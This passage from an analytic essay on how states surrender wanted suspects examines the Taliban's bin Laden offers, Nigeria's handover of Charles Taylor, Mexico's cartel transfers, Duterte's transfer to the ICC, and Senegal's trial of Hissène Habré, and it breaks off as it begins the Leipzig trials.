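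The next day Abdul Kabir, the deputy prime minister, told foreign journalists in Jalalabad that bin Laden could go to a neutral country for trial. "It can be negotiated provided the US gives us evidence", he said, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *Bush says no to new offer by Taliban*. The US would have to stop bombing, and Fox News quoted him as saying the country must be one that would never "come under pressure from the United States". Kabir had apparently dropped the requirement that the country be Islamic. But he would not name a country until he had seen the evidence, and it is not obvious which country would have been free of US pressure in October 2001.

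Bush rejected the offer almost at once. In the official transcript, *Exchange With Reporters on Returning From Camp David, Maryland* (Bush, 2001), he calls the matter "nonnegotiable" and says there is "no need to discuss innocence or guilt". He also says, "I don't know what the offer is." American officials described the offer as a delaying tactic prompted by desperation, according to The Seattle Times' *Bush* (2001).

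On the day Kabir spoke, a Saudi newspaper printed an interview in which Omar again refused to hand bin Laden over. Dawn reported that Omar would accept only a trial in Afghanistan or before Islamic scholars from three countries, though observers from the OIC and the West could attend. To take up Kabir's offer, officials in Washington would have had to decide whether he spoke for Omar.

Muttawakil told Porter years later that he had gone further at a secret meeting in Islamabad on 15 October. He said he had offered to put bin Laden in the custody of the OIC, which would try him for the attacks of 11 September, or to have Afghanistan and two other Islamic governments set up a special court. He also said he had dropped the demand for evidence.

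If this account is right, the offer was the best the Taliban ever made. However, press reports at the time only outlined it, and the details come from Muttawakil alone. Porter quotes Bush as rejecting it with the words "They must have not heard", but Bush said this on 14 October, the day before the meeting, so the quotation cannot show how Washington responded to Muttawakil or whether the offer reached the president.

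### A way out, or a way to gain time

People who believe the Taliban were sincere often cite American cables, one of which, according to Dawn, describes the Taliban as "looking for a way out of the problem with Bin Laden". Muttawakil said the same in Al Jazeera's *Taliban ‘offered bin Laden trial before 9/11’* (2011). He explained that the Taliban preferred the OIC, which they considered neutral, because they had no treaty with a government that did not recognise them. They also resented the United Nations, where their opponents held Afghanistan's seat.

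Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's Afghan operations in the 1980s, blames the Americans for missing the Taliban's message, which he sums up in The Washington Post's *Taliban Met With U.S. Often* (2001) as "Do something to help us give him up". He believes that when the Taliban announced they had lost bin Laden, they were hinting that they no longer protected him and that the Americans could take him. That theory does not fit September 2001, when, RFE/RL (2001) reported, the Taliban first claimed not to know where bin Laden was, then admitted that he was under their control, partly for "his safety".

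The Taliban's treatment of bin Laden before the attacks is better evidence of their intentions than hints are. *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror*, another article by Porter, published by Common Dreams, reports that in February 1999 the Taliban took away his satellite telephone and replaced his bodyguards with ten of their own officers, which led to an exchange of gunfire. That July, two Arab militants warned him in an e-mail, "Talk about closing down the camps has spread."

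The Taliban would hardly have risked a gunfight with bin Laden's men if they had been entirely content to have him as a guest. But restricting him did not mean they were preparing to surrender him. In November 1998 Muttawakil had told an American diplomat that the aim was to limit bin Laden's activities until he chose to leave, and the clerics asked for much the same thing in 2001. Both suggest that many of the Taliban wanted a way out but preferred that bin Laden go somewhere else as a free man, while Washington wanted him brought before a court.

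The American government asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden more than thirty times between 1996 and the summer of 2001, without success. These refusals are weaker evidence of bad faith than their number suggests, because a host can reject an unconditional request and still mean its own conditional offer. Libya, for example, refused a direct demand for years while its offer of a trial abroad was genuine.

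The Taliban's conduct between requests is a stronger reason to doubt them. According to The Washington Post, the Americans offered in early 1999 to show them further evidence if they sent a delegation to New York, but the Taliban did not send one. An American official complained that "they kept saying they would do something and they did exactly nothing". Inderfurth concluded that the calls for evidence were mainly a delaying tactic. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that after 1998 the Taliban learned to live with outside pressure, using "a familiar mix of stalling tactics again and again".

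Grenier told Al Jazeera that the United States had considered the offers of a trial a "ploy". He also said that American officials did not trust the Taliban's "ability to conduct a proper trial", which is a separate objection, because the Taliban might have sincerely offered a trial that no American government could accept. An Afghan court that had already acquitted bin Laden was of little use to the prosecution, even if its judges were sincere.

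### Four marks of a serious offer

A host that means to surrender a suspect and one that is playing for time may use the same words, so a requesting state needs to look for commitments that would be costly to a host that was only stalling. Four are especially useful:

1. **A named court.** The other side can check who the judges are and what law they apply. A host that promises only "a neutral country" can object to every country proposed.
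2. **A date.** Once it passes, everyone can see that the host has broken its word.
3. **Custody before trial.** The suspect can no longer plan attacks or escape while the governments argue, and the host loses much of what it gained by sheltering him.
4. **Acceptance of a possible conviction.** The host agrees beforehand where the suspect would serve a sentence, or at least that the verdict will stand.

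Libya eventually met all four. The table compares the Taliban's main offers with the first three. It includes a proposal from around 1999 or 2000 that a source close to the Taliban described to The Washington Post. Under this proposal, Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia and the United States would each have chosen one Islamic jurist for a panel. When the Americans refused, the Taliban said one Islamic jurist on the panel would be enough.

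| Offer | Named court | Date | Custody before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to Saudi Arabia, June 1998 | None | None | Saudi custody implied |
| Taliban supreme court, autumn 1998 | Yes, under Taliban control | Deadline for evidence only | None |
| Scholars from three countries, October 1999 | A panel without named members | None | None |
| Three jurists, one chosen by Washington | A panel with an agreed method of selection | None | Handover to the panel |
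| Voluntary departure, 20 September 2001 | None | "An appropriate time" | None |
| Trial in Afghanistan, autumn 2001 | None named | None | Guards, partly for bin Laden's safety |
| Kabir's third country, 14 October 2001 | None; he refused to name the country | None | Handover to that country |
| Muttawakil's offer, 15 October 2001, by his own account | OIC trial or a court of three governments | None | OIC custody |

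On the fourth mark, none of the reported terms said where bin Laden would serve a sentence or committed the Taliban to accept a guilty verdict. The closest was Jalil's assurance in February 1999 that the Taliban would act according to Islamic law once they had seen the evidence. The supreme court trial also shows that an offer that names a court and a deadline can still be worthless if the host controls the judges and what evidence they see.

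The offers look weak by this test, but the test is somewhat unfair to the Taliban, who could not set up a court in another country on their own. Libya named a date only after Britain and the United States had offered it a complete plan for a court, and the Taliban never received a comparable plan. When the Taliban proposed a panel of three jurists, one of them chosen by Washington, the United States should at least have asked where the panel would sit and who would hold bin Laden.

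The Taliban did, however, have the power to detain bin Laden. They had armed men around him from February 1999 and could have announced that he was under arrest until all sides agreed on a court. Libya had kept its two suspects under house arrest for years on that basis. The Taliban never announced an arrest, even in the last week of September 2001, when one might have given Pakistan an argument for delaying the war.

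The most likely explanation is that the people who made the best offers could not carry them out. Osmani and Muttawakil probably wanted a settlement. Al Jazeera mentions reports that Muttawakil was still trying to persuade Omar to part ways with bin Laden after the bombing began, which would mean that he had no authority to surrender bin Laden when he went to Islamabad. Omar had told the world that Islam's prestige was at stake, and he publicly refused a handover on 13 and 14 October. He seems to have agreed only once to give up bin Laden, in June 1998 to Prince Turki, before anyone had bombed Afghanistan over bin Laden.

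Washington could have tested the offers by proposing a court and a handover date. It would have given up little by doing so in 1999 or 2000, and a refusal would have strengthened the American case for sanctions. In October 2001 it would have had to stop a war, while al-Qaeda was threatening further attacks, to find out whether a deputy prime minister spoke for his leader. By then Bush was also demanding the whole al-Qaeda organisation, the destruction of its camps and the release of the imprisoned aid workers, so no offer limited to bin Laden could have met his terms.

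Porter argues that Bush gave up his only real opportunity to stop bin Laden by refusing, because the American military had no plan to block his escape. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan within weeks, and American forces did not kill him until May 2011. This is a serious criticism of the war plan, but it is not evidence that Omar would have honoured an agreement.

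## Surrender by another route or under another name: Charles Taylor and recent transfers

In March 2006 President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria gave up Charles Taylor, a warlord who had become president of Liberia in 1997. Obasanjo had sheltered Taylor as a guest for more than two and a half years, and he sent him home to Liberia instead of to the court that wanted him. That court was the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the United Nations and the Sierra Leonean government had set up in Freetown. It accused Taylor of backing the rebels who killed, raped and mutilated civilians in Sierra Leone's civil war.

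### Why Nigeria took Taylor in

The court made its indictment public on 4 June 2003, while Taylor was in Ghana for peace talks. Ghana let him fly home. Rebels were besieging Monrovia, Liberia's capital, and President Bush was publicly calling on Taylor to leave. In July Obasanjo flew to Monrovia to offer Taylor asylum. Archive footage in the BBC's *Liberia's Taylor given asylum in Nigeria* shows the visit. On 11 August Taylor handed power to his vice-president and boarded a Nigerian plane with the presidents of Ghana and South Africa. "God willing, I will be back", he said, according to the history website Liberia Past and Present.

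Nigeria had its own reasons to want Taylor out of Liberia. PBS reported that week that Nigerian soldiers made up almost all of the West African force trying to secure parts of the country, and that a former Nigerian ruler, Abdulsalami Abubakar, had been a leading mediator at the peace talks. Campaigners who wanted Taylor to stand trial acknowledged, in a statement published by Scoop as *Nigeria*, that the United States, the African Union and others had supported the asylum as a temporary measure to secure a peaceful transition. Amnesty International quotes Obasanjo as calling it a "humanitarian action".

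Members of the US Congress soon began pressing Nigeria to hand Taylor over, although the Bush administration had supported the asylum. On 17 November 2003 Human Rights Watch urged Obasanjo to settle the matter before he hosted a Commonwealth summit in December. Eight days later he told foreign reporters that he would surrender Taylor if Liberia asked. *Nigeria Will Surrender Taylor for Trial* (McKenzie, 2003) describes this as his first public sign of willingness. He put it gently, saying that if Liberia's new government wanted Taylor to face charges there, "then I believe he will understand sufficiently the need to ...", according to the Mail & Guardian.

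Obasanjo's condition that Liberia ask for Taylor conceded very little at the time, because Gyude Bryant, Liberia's interim leader, feared that war crimes trials would harm reconciliation and had not pressed for Taylor's return. Obasanjo later narrowed the condition, saying he would consider a request from a duly elected government, which Liberia could not have before its elections in late 2005. The condition let him delay, but it also gave him a way to justify a handover. Nigeria had taken Taylor in for the sake of peace in Liberia, and an elected Liberian president could say, with more authority than a foreign prosecutor, that peace no longer required his asylum.

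Another option for Obasanjo was to expel Taylor for breaking the terms of his asylum, which forbade him to interfere in Liberian or regional politics. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nigeria Says Taylor Cannot Stay If Terms of Asylum Violated* (2005) reports that a Nigerian diplomat at the United Nations said in May 2005, at the launch of a study of Taylor's finances, that Taylor could not stay if he was shown to have interfered. Expelling him on these grounds would have protected Nigeria's reputation for keeping its word. But Nigeria would have had to admit that it had failed to control him, and the decision would have been Obasanjo's alone.

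### From Calabar to The Hague

Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, took office in January 2006 and asked Nigeria to hand over Taylor in March. On 25 March Nigeria announced that it would end his asylum and turn him over to the Liberian government, as OODA Loop noted in a brief at the time. Nigeria did not detain him, and two nights later he disappeared from his villa in Calabar, in southern Nigeria.

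Obasanjo was about to meet Bush in Washington, and the White House hinted that Bush might cancel, according to press reports summarised by the jewellery trade magazine JCK. On 29 March Nigerian officers caught Taylor near the border with Cameroon, hundreds of miles from his villa, and the meeting went ahead. The speed of the capture made some people suspect that Nigeria could have held him all along. Nigeria had announced his surrender before securing him, whether officials had helped him leave or merely failed to watch him.

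Nigeria flew Taylor to Monrovia that day. United Nations peacekeepers arrested him at the airport and put him on a helicopter to Freetown. They could do so because the Security Council, in Resolution 1638 of November 2005, had told its mission in Liberia to detain Taylor if he returned and transfer him to the Special Court. So Obasanjo must have known where Taylor would end up when he agreed to send him to Liberia. The detour let Obasanjo say truthfully that he had answered a neighbour's request, though it did not hide the transfer to the court.

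Liberia benefited from the arrangement too. Sirleaf's request for Taylor satisfied the foreign governments whose aid she needed, but he still had followers in Liberia and allies in its new legislature. A trial there, or even a few weeks in a Monrovia jail, could have brought his supporters onto the streets. Instead, foreign soldiers arrested him at the airport, and he went no further into the country.

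Sierra Leone and its neighbours feared that a long trial in Freetown would cause unrest. Within days of Taylor's arrival, the Special Court asked to hold the trial in the Netherlands, where the Lockerbie court had sat. It would keep its own judges and law and borrow a courtroom from the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent war crimes court in The Hague. The Dutch government agreed on condition that the Security Council provided a legal basis and that another country took Taylor after the trial. Britain promised on 15 June 2006 to imprison him if the court convicted him. The next day the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1688, which approved the transfer and left the Special Court in sole charge of the case.

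Each government therefore had to accept only part of the risk. Nigeria gave Taylor up but did not deliver him to a prosecutor. Liberia requested him but did not have to guard him, and Sierra Leone got its trial without the crowds. The Netherlands agreed to hold him only during the case, and Britain agreed to imprison him if he was convicted. The victims lost most from the move, because the courtroom was now some three thousand miles away.

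On 26 April 2012 the judges found Taylor guilty on all eleven counts, for aiding and abetting the rebels' crimes and for helping to plan some of them. They rejected the prosecution's larger claim that he had commanded the rebels. In May they sentenced him to fifty years. He lost his appeal in September 2013. Now 78, he is serving the sentence in Britain.

### The objection about broken asylum promises

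Critics of the surrender argue that it will make future wars longer. A ruler who is losing a war and faces an indictment has less reason to accept exile if he sees that Taylor gave up power for a refuge that lasted thirty-one months. If he fights on instead, the civilians in his capital will suffer. Mediators can also no longer make a credible offer of refuge.

What Nigeria promised Taylor is uncertain. Amnesty International told Obasanjo that neither he nor his officials had explicitly offered immunity when they invited Taylor, but that people inferred it because Nigeria knew about the indictment and the international arrest warrant. Obasanjo did not speak publicly of giving Taylor up until three months after Taylor arrived. When Taylor boarded the plane, he had good reason to think he was safe.

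Human rights organisations reply that Taylor was entitled only to physical safety. Human Rights Watch said so on 11 August 2003, the day he left Liberia, and argued that the guarantee must not shield him from the Special Court. Amnesty International added that a promise of immunity would itself show "blatant disregard for international law". These are good arguments that Nigeria was free to surrender him, but they do little to answer the objection, which concerns what rulers expect rather than what the law allows. If no government may lawfully promise immunity, a cautious ruler should not trust any offer of asylum.

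A better reply is that rulers have kept going into exile. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia flew to Equatorial Guinea in January 2017 as West African troops entered his country, and Bashar al-Assad of Syria fled to Russia in December 2024. Both had seen what happened to Taylor, but neither Equatorial Guinea nor Russia belongs to the ICC, and neither was likely to respond to pressure from human rights groups. Research by the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric supports part of the objection. He found that since the late 1990s, when international prosecution became a real prospect, rulers implicated in atrocities have been much less likely than others to go into exile.

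In Taylor's case, the bargain seems to have been worthwhile. His departure spared Monrovia a final assault, and Liberia held its election before anyone arrested him. The harm is to later negotiations, where it is hard to detect and even harder to measure. A host could reduce this harm by stating at the outset what would end the asylum, such as a request from an elected government. Taylor might still have accepted such terms in August 2003, when rebels were already in parts of his capital, but a ruler in a stronger position probably would not.

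### Mexico's transfers to the United States

On 27 February 2025 Mexico flew 29 prisoners to the United States, days before new American tariffs on Mexican goods were due to take effect. They included Rafael Caro Quintero, whom American officials had pursued for decades over the 1985 murder of a drug enforcement agent. Mexico sent 26 more in August, all named in *Lista de los 26 líderes del narcotráfico* (Ruiz, 2025), and another 37 in January 2026, bringing the total to 92. At least one more transfer followed in the summer of 2026.

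The two countries have an extradition treaty, but Mexico relied on its National Security Law instead, according to Sánchez Ley (2026), in *Narcos impugnan figura legal usada por México para entregar capos a EU*. A prisoner can challenge each stage of an extradition in court, and Caro Quintero had held his off since his arrest in 2022. A transfer on grounds of national security took hours, and it let the government describe the surrender as its own choice, made to protect Mexico. The security ministry justified its haste and secrecy in transferring a group of 26, apparently the one sent in August 2025, by arguing that the men still had active roles or great influence in criminal organisations, as El Imparcial's *México extradita a EEUU a 26 criminales de alto rango* (2026) reports. The newspaper's headline nevertheless calls the transfer an extradition.

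Omar García Harfuch, the security minister, defended the policy in July 2026 after Mexico handed over Mauro Alberto Núñez Ojeda. Núñez is accused of piloting the plane that took the drug lord Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada to the United States in 2024, apparently against his will. "We expel those who generate violence", García Harfuch said, as quoted in El Financiero's *Harfuch justifica entrega del piloto que llevó al ‘Mayo’ a EU* (2026). "Expel" is a strange word to use for citizens, since expulsion under Mexico's constitution applies to foreigners. According to GlobalMedia's *García Harfuch asegura que entrega de Mauro Alberto*, he also said that Mexico sent Núñez because he was dangerous, although it could have refused to extradite him. That supports the government's claim that it acted by choice, but it also means that Núñez lost protections that an extradition case might have given him.

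One of those protections lets Mexico, which has abolished the death penalty, refuse extradition under the treaty unless the United States promises not to execute the prisoner. The first group seems to have left without such a promise, since American prosecutors did not rule out the death penalty for Caro Quintero until August 2025. The US Justice Department gave an assurance before the August group left, which spared a Mexican president the risk of having to explain an execution.

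Some of the prisoners had tried to stop their removal in court and failed. Sánchez Ley reports that by June 2026 prisoners already in the United States were asking Mexican judges to rule against the legal basis of the transfers. A ruling in their favour could prevent further transfers, but Mexican judges cannot order an American prison to send anyone back.

Meanwhile, American officials have been returning people wanted in Mexico. El Financiero's *México y EU siguen con ‘trueque’ de fugitivos* (2026) calls this a "trueque", or swap, and in October El Imparcial's *EEUU entrega a México más de 20 fugitivos* (2026) put the total at more than 370 since President Trump returned to office. The exchange gives President Claudia Sheinbaum an answer to critics who accuse her of obeying Washington, even if the fugitives Mexico receives are less notorious than the cartel leaders it sends.

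The national security argument works best for men whom the host already regards as its enemies. In 2026 the United States accused Rubén Rocha of drug trafficking. He had been elected governor of Sinaloa as the candidate of Sheinbaum's party. Sara Carter, Trump's drug policy chief, said in October that Washington would pursue the cartels' accomplices even if one was "the governor". El Financiero's *Zar antidrogas de EU reitera que van contra cárteles y cómplices* (2026) describes a year of complaints from Sheinbaum about American interference. She can hardly present surrendering a political ally as ridding Mexico of a public enemy, so a politician's case would revive the fear of exposure that made Libya cautious about its two agents.

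### Duterte and the duty to Interpol

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines had repeatedly promised not to help the ICC investigate his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, over thousands of killings in a campaign against drugs. Duterte had taken the country out of the court in 2019. Police arrested him when he landed in Manila at 9:20 a.m. on 11 March 2025, and by 11:03 p.m. he was on a plane to The Hague.

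Marcos went on television the same evening and said he had kept his promise. The ICC issued the warrant, but the request to carry it out came through Interpol, which passes messages between national police forces. "We did this because Interpol asked us to do it", he said, according to the official transcript, RTVM's *Presidential Address at Kalayaan Hall, Malacañan Palace* (2025). He added that if the Philippines refused, Interpol would stop helping it find its own fugitives.

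The government had prepared this argument months earlier. On 13 November 2024 Lucas Bersamin, the president's executive secretary, said that if the ICC went through Interpol, the government would "feel obliged" to consider the request, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PH may cooperate with Interpol over ICC probe on Duterte drug war*. The next day a reporter asked Marcos whether this would amount to cooperating with the ICC after all. RTVM's *Media Interview in Tagaytay City* (2024) records his reply: "We do not cooperate with the ICC." Pressed on whether Duterte would still end up before the court, he said only, "We'll see how far it goes."

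The argument is legally weak. Interpol cannot order a state to arrest anyone, and the justice department itself had said in August 2024 that an Interpol red notice, a request to locate and provisionally arrest a person, would not lead to automatic arrests (ABS-CBN News' *DOJ* (2024)). Manila received only a diffusion, not a red notice. A diffusion goes directly to member countries, and Interpol had not checked this one, according to Senator Imee Marcos in *Chairperson’s Report*. She found that the police were preparing the arrest by 10 March, the day before the diffusion arrived. She concluded that the government had no duty to act and wanted to destroy the Duterte family before the 2028 presidential election.

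The senator is the president's sister but sided with the Dutertes, and her report reads like a case for the defence. Her theory that every change in the government's position followed a political quarrel is hard to prove. But her point about Interpol matches the justice department's statements in 2024, and nobody disputes that the two families' alliance had collapsed by early 2025. If she is right about the motive, Marcos was glad to be rid of Duterte and cited Interpol only to reconcile the surrender with his earlier promises. Libya's Dbeibah had used Interpol in much the same way in Masud's case.

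The government had a better legal argument in Republic Act 9851, a Philippine statute of 2009. Section 17 lets the authorities surrender a suspect to an international court that is already handling the case, but only "pursuant to the applicable extradition laws and treaties". Senator Marcos argues that no treaty applied once the country had left the ICC. Justice Secretary Jesus Crispin Remulla answered at her hearing that the court lacked jurisdiction over the Philippines but had it over individuals, a distinction that let the government use the court without rejoining it.

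Three of Duterte's children petitioned the Supreme Court for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires officials to justify holding a person, the day after his arrest. Malaya's *DOJ* (2025) reported the justice department's reply that officials no longer held him and that helping Interpol was a political matter judges could not review. On 11 November 2026 the court dismissed the petitions by nine votes to four because Duterte was out of its reach. Murcia (2026), in *Supreme Court Dismisses Duterte Habeas Corpus Petitions, Declares Issue Moot*, notes that the majority expressly left open whether the arrest and transfer had been lawful.

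ICC judges confirmed in April 2026 that they could try Duterte despite the Philippines' withdrawal from the court, according to JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Philippines ex-president Duterte case* (2026). The alleged crimes date from before the withdrawal took effect. His trial opened on 30 November, and he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity. The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders as a sample of a much larger number, ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) reports. He is 81, and no verdict is expected before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial* (2026).

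The Philippine justices disagreed about what to call the handover. Maria Filomena Singh, who voted with the majority, said it was a surrender and not an extradition, because the ICC is not a state. Antonio Kho, who dissented, thought it unconstitutional to send a citizen to a foreign tribunal without a court's prior approval, whatever the transfer was called. Murcia (2026), in *Supreme Court Justices Clash Over Dismissal of Duterte Habeas Corpus Petitions*, also reports Kho's warning that the government could avoid judicial scrutiny in future by moving prisoners abroad quickly.

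## Trying the suspect in the host state: Hissène Habré and the Leipzig trials

A government that will not send a suspect abroad, whatever the handover is called, can offer to try him itself. This is the easiest concession for a host, since nobody leaves its territory and its own judges give the verdict. The host's control of the court also makes it the riskiest concession for the requesting state to accept. Taliban judges, for example, acquitted bin Laden. Senegal and Germany both got their accusers to accept a trial at home. In 2016 a court in Senegal sentenced Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, to life in prison. The Allies first demanded that Germany hand over some nine hundred men for war crimes, but in 1921 Germany's highest court tried twelve of them and convicted six.

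### Why Senegal would not send Habré to Belgium

Habré ruled Chad from June 1982 until December 1990, when Idriss Déby, his former defence adviser, overthrew him. Habré fled to Senegal, which gave him asylum. A Chadian truth commission accused his government of systematic torture and put the number of deaths under his rule at 40,000.

Chadian victims filed a complaint against Habré in Dakar, Senegal, in January 2000, and a judge indicted him within days. That July an appeal court annulled the case because Senegalese law did not let courts try a foreigner for crimes committed abroad against other foreigners. Other victims then turned to Belgium, whose law at the time allowed such cases. Belgium investigated for four years and asked for Habré's extradition in September 2005. The same appeal court in Dakar declined to rule on the request, holding that a former head of state kept his immunity.

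Reed Brody, who helped run the victims' campaign, describes the opposition to trying Habré in a 2017 account published by Brot für die Welt, a German aid organisation. Habré's supporters argued that one of Europe's bloodiest colonial powers had no moral right to try an African leader, and much of the Senegalese public agreed. According to Brody, Habré had emptied Chad's treasury before he fled and used the money to build support in Senegal. Two ministers under President Abdoulaye Wade had been Habré's lawyers, and leaders of the country's largest Muslim brotherhood lobbied against a trial.

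Brody was a party to the fight, but the later record supports him in one respect. Wade resisted a trial in Dakar for years, which he would have had little reason to do if Belgium's colonial past had been the only obstacle.

### A mandate from the African Union

The day after the court's ruling in November 2005, Senegal referred the case to the African Union (AU). Wade also gave Habré 48 hours to put his affairs in order and planned to send him to Nigeria, whose president, Obasanjo, chaired the AU. Obasanjo, who was already sheltering Taylor, reportedly refused to take Habré.

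In July 2006 the AU's heads of state told Senegal to try Habré "on behalf of Africa", in a Senegalese court. This met the objection to trying him in Europe, and Wade could present the trial as a service to the continent instead of a response to a Belgian warrant. Brody thinks the AU's lawyers also saw an advantage in prosecuting African crimes in Africa while the AU was quarrelling with the International Criminal Court.

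The victims' supporters had wanted a quicker trial. In May 2006 Human Rights Watch's *African Union* called extradition to Belgium "the most realistic option for ensuring a prompt and fair trial". It was probably right about speed, since almost ten years passed between the mandate and the verdict.

Senegal changed its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008 so that its courts could hear the case. Wade then insisted that foreign donors pay the whole cost in advance. Human Rights Watch's *The Case of Hissène Habré before the Extraordinary African Chambers in Senegal* (2016) puts his demand at €27.4 million, while Brody puts it at €33 million. After three years of talks, Senegal and the donors agreed on €8.6 million in November 2010.

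That same month the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc, ruled on a petition from Habré. It found that trying him under the new laws could violate the rule against retroactive punishment, and that Senegal could try him only in a special court of an international character. The ruling seemed to rule out a trial, because even the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which Brody calls the cheapest court of that kind, had cost about €270 million, roughly thirty times the budget for Habré's trial. The victims suspected that Senegal had colluded with Habré to lose the case, because the country's foreign minister had once been his lawyer, but Brody offers no further evidence of this.

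In January 2011 the AU proposed an inexpensive way to comply. Senegal would set up special chambers inside its existing courts, and the AU would appoint judges from other African countries to preside over the trial and any appeal. Wade rejected the plan, then negotiated over it, and in May withdrew from the talks. He announced that he was expelling Habré to Chad, where a court had sentenced him to death in his absence, but backed down when even the victims' lawyers objected. He also arranged for Rwanda to hold the trial. Two of the victims' leaders, who doubted that a Rwandan court would be independent, flew there and talked the authorities out of it.

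### The judgment of July 2012

Belgium had sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice in February 2009. Senegal told the judges that only a lack of money was holding up the trial, and promised to keep Habré in the country while the case was pending.

The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012) rejected all of Senegal's excuses for the delay: a shortage of funds, the referral to the AU, the ECOWAS ruling and the gaps in its own law. The judges found by fourteen votes to two that Senegal had broken the Convention against Torture by failing to submit the case for prosecution. They unanimously ordered it to do so "without further delay" if it did not extradite Habré. Belgium won the case, but because extradition was only an option, Senegal could comply fully without sending a former African president to Brussels.

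Senegal also had a new president, Macky Sall, who had defeated Wade in March 2012. While in opposition, Sall had told the campaigners that he was embarrassed by his country's handling of the case. In August his government agreed with the AU to create the chambers, which opened in February 2013.

The election probably mattered more than the judgment. Wade had the budget from November 2010 and the AU's plan from January 2011, but together they did not persuade him to go ahead with the trial. The judgment was still useful to Sall, who reportedly told people that going ahead was politically risky. Brody says that Sall's prime minister was Habré's friend and banker and opposed the trial. After July 2012 Sall could tell such critics that if Habré did not face a court in Dakar, Senegal would have to send him to one in Belgium.

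### The Extraordinary African Chambers

The new court had four chambers, for investigation, indictment, trial and appeal. Senegalese judges filled the first two. The trial and appeal chambers each had two Senegalese judges and a president from another AU country. Human Rights Watch published these rules in an unofficial translation, *Statute of the Extraordinary African Chambers within the courts of Senegal* (2013).

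The foreign presiding judges were a weaker safeguard than they may seem. Senegal's justice minister nominated the judges and prosecutors, and the head of the African Union's Commission appointed them. The AU chose even Gberdao Gustave Kam of Burkina Faso, who presided over the trial, on Senegal's recommendation (African Union, 2015). The statute also let a majority decide, so the two Senegalese judges could have outvoted him. As an outsider, he could still run the hearings, and he would have been an awkward witness to any interference.

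The judges applied the statute first and Senegalese law where it had no provision. The statute covered genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture committed in Chad during Habré's rule, defined much as other international courts define them. It ruled out immunity for heads of state, the ground on which the Dakar court had declined to rule in 2005, and gave no effect to amnesties. The maximum sentence was life imprisonment, to be served in Senegal or another AU country, and the appeal chamber's decision was final.

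Chad contributed the most to the court's budget, about €3 million. The European Union gave €2 million, the Netherlands €1 million, and the AU and the United States $1 million each. Belgium, which had sought Habré's extradition to try him itself, gave €500,000. It also sat with the other donors on a committee, chaired by the AU, that reviewed the court's administration.

Chad's role was the most awkward part of the arrangement because Déby, by then its president, had commanded Habré's forces during a wave of killings in southern Chad in 1984. The statute allowed the chambers to charge him, but they did not. When the prosecutor sought five more officials, Chad refused to hand over the two it held and tried them at home. Brody reports that Déby was said to fear being implicated. Habré ended up as the only defendant, which left other perpetrators out of the chambers' reach but did not weaken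 the evidence against him.

The investigating judges charged Habré in July 2013 and spent nineteen months on the case. They made four trips to Chad, took statements from about 2,500 people and used the file that Belgian investigators had compiled. The trial opened on 20 July 2015. Habré called the court an "Extraordinary Administrative Committee" of officials carrying out political orders, and his lawyers stayed away. The court appointed three Senegalese lawyers for him and adjourned for 45 days. When the trial resumed in September, guards carried him in kicking and screaming. The court sat for 56 days and heard 93 witnesses.

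On 30 May 2016 the Extraordinary African Chambers in Dakar convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, and sentenced him to life. An appeal chamber under a Malian judge upheld the sentence on 27 April 2017. It overturned one finding, that Habré had personally raped a prisoner, because the indictment had not included that charge, but it stressed that it did not doubt the woman's word. Habré died in Dakar in August 2021 while serving his sentence.

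Much of the praise for the trial comes from Human Rights Watch and Brody, who had spent years trying to bring it about. The appeal ruling is better evidence that the judges were independent, because they dropped the most dramatic finding in the case on a point of procedure that helped only the defendant. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Habré's boycott weakened his defence, since his appointed lawyers had to question witnesses without his help.

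### Why both sides could accept it

Four features of the arrangement made it acceptable to Senegal, to Belgium or to both.

- **The African mandate** answered the objection that a former colonial power was judging an African leader. It did little for Belgium, which told Senegal in 2006 that the duty to act lay with Senegal alone, whatever the AU decided.
- **The foreign presiding judges** satisfied the ECOWAS ruling and gave Belgium some assurance that the trial would be genuine. Because they were African, they cost Senegal no pride.
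- **The outside money** took away the excuse on which Wade had relied longest, and gave the donors a view of how the court was run.
- **The binding judgment** gave Sall a reason to proceed that did not depend on Belgium's wishes. It also protected Belgium, because Senegal would have been defying the court if it had stalled again.

Only the last of these was missing when Wade walked out of the talks in May 2011.

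### The unpaid compensation

The appeal chamber ordered Habré to pay 82 billion CFA francs, about €123 million, to 7,396 victims. Individual awards ranged from about €15,000 to €30,000, but the court had traced only about €600,000 of his assets, or roughly €80 per victim. The prosecutor's choice of charges may have made the shortage worse, because the statute allowed the judges to confiscate only property that came from the crimes of which they had convicted Habré. *Victims Justice Reparations and Asset Forfeiture at the Extraordinary African Chambers* therefore questions why the prosecutor never charged him with pillage.

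The judges left the search for more assets and the payment of victims to a trust fund under the AU, which is still not working more than nine years later. Leral.net's *Affaire Hissène Habré* (2026) reports that campaigners and Jacqueline Moudeïna, the victims' lead lawyer, raised the matter with Senegal's justice minister, Moussa Sarr, in October 2026. Sarr replied that it was now a diplomatic question and that they should take it up with the AU's Commission, because Senegal had held the trial under an AU mandate. Senegal was thus using the mandate that had helped it accept the trial to disclaim responsibility for what the trial had left undone. Chad began making modest payments to victims in 2024, but from its own funds rather than from Habré's assets or the trust fund.

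The fund depends on voluntary contributions, and once the court had convicted Habré, no government had a pressing reason to contribute. The victims would have been in a stronger position if the donors had paid into the fund before the trial, when they were already negotiating a budget.

### The Leipzig trials

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to hand over anyone the Allies accused of war crimes for trial by Allied military courts. In February 1920 the Allies presented a list of about nine hundred names, including Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had headed the army and was a national hero. The head of the German delegation in Paris resigned rather than pass the list on. The government in Berlin warned that it could not carry out the arrests and might fall if it tried.

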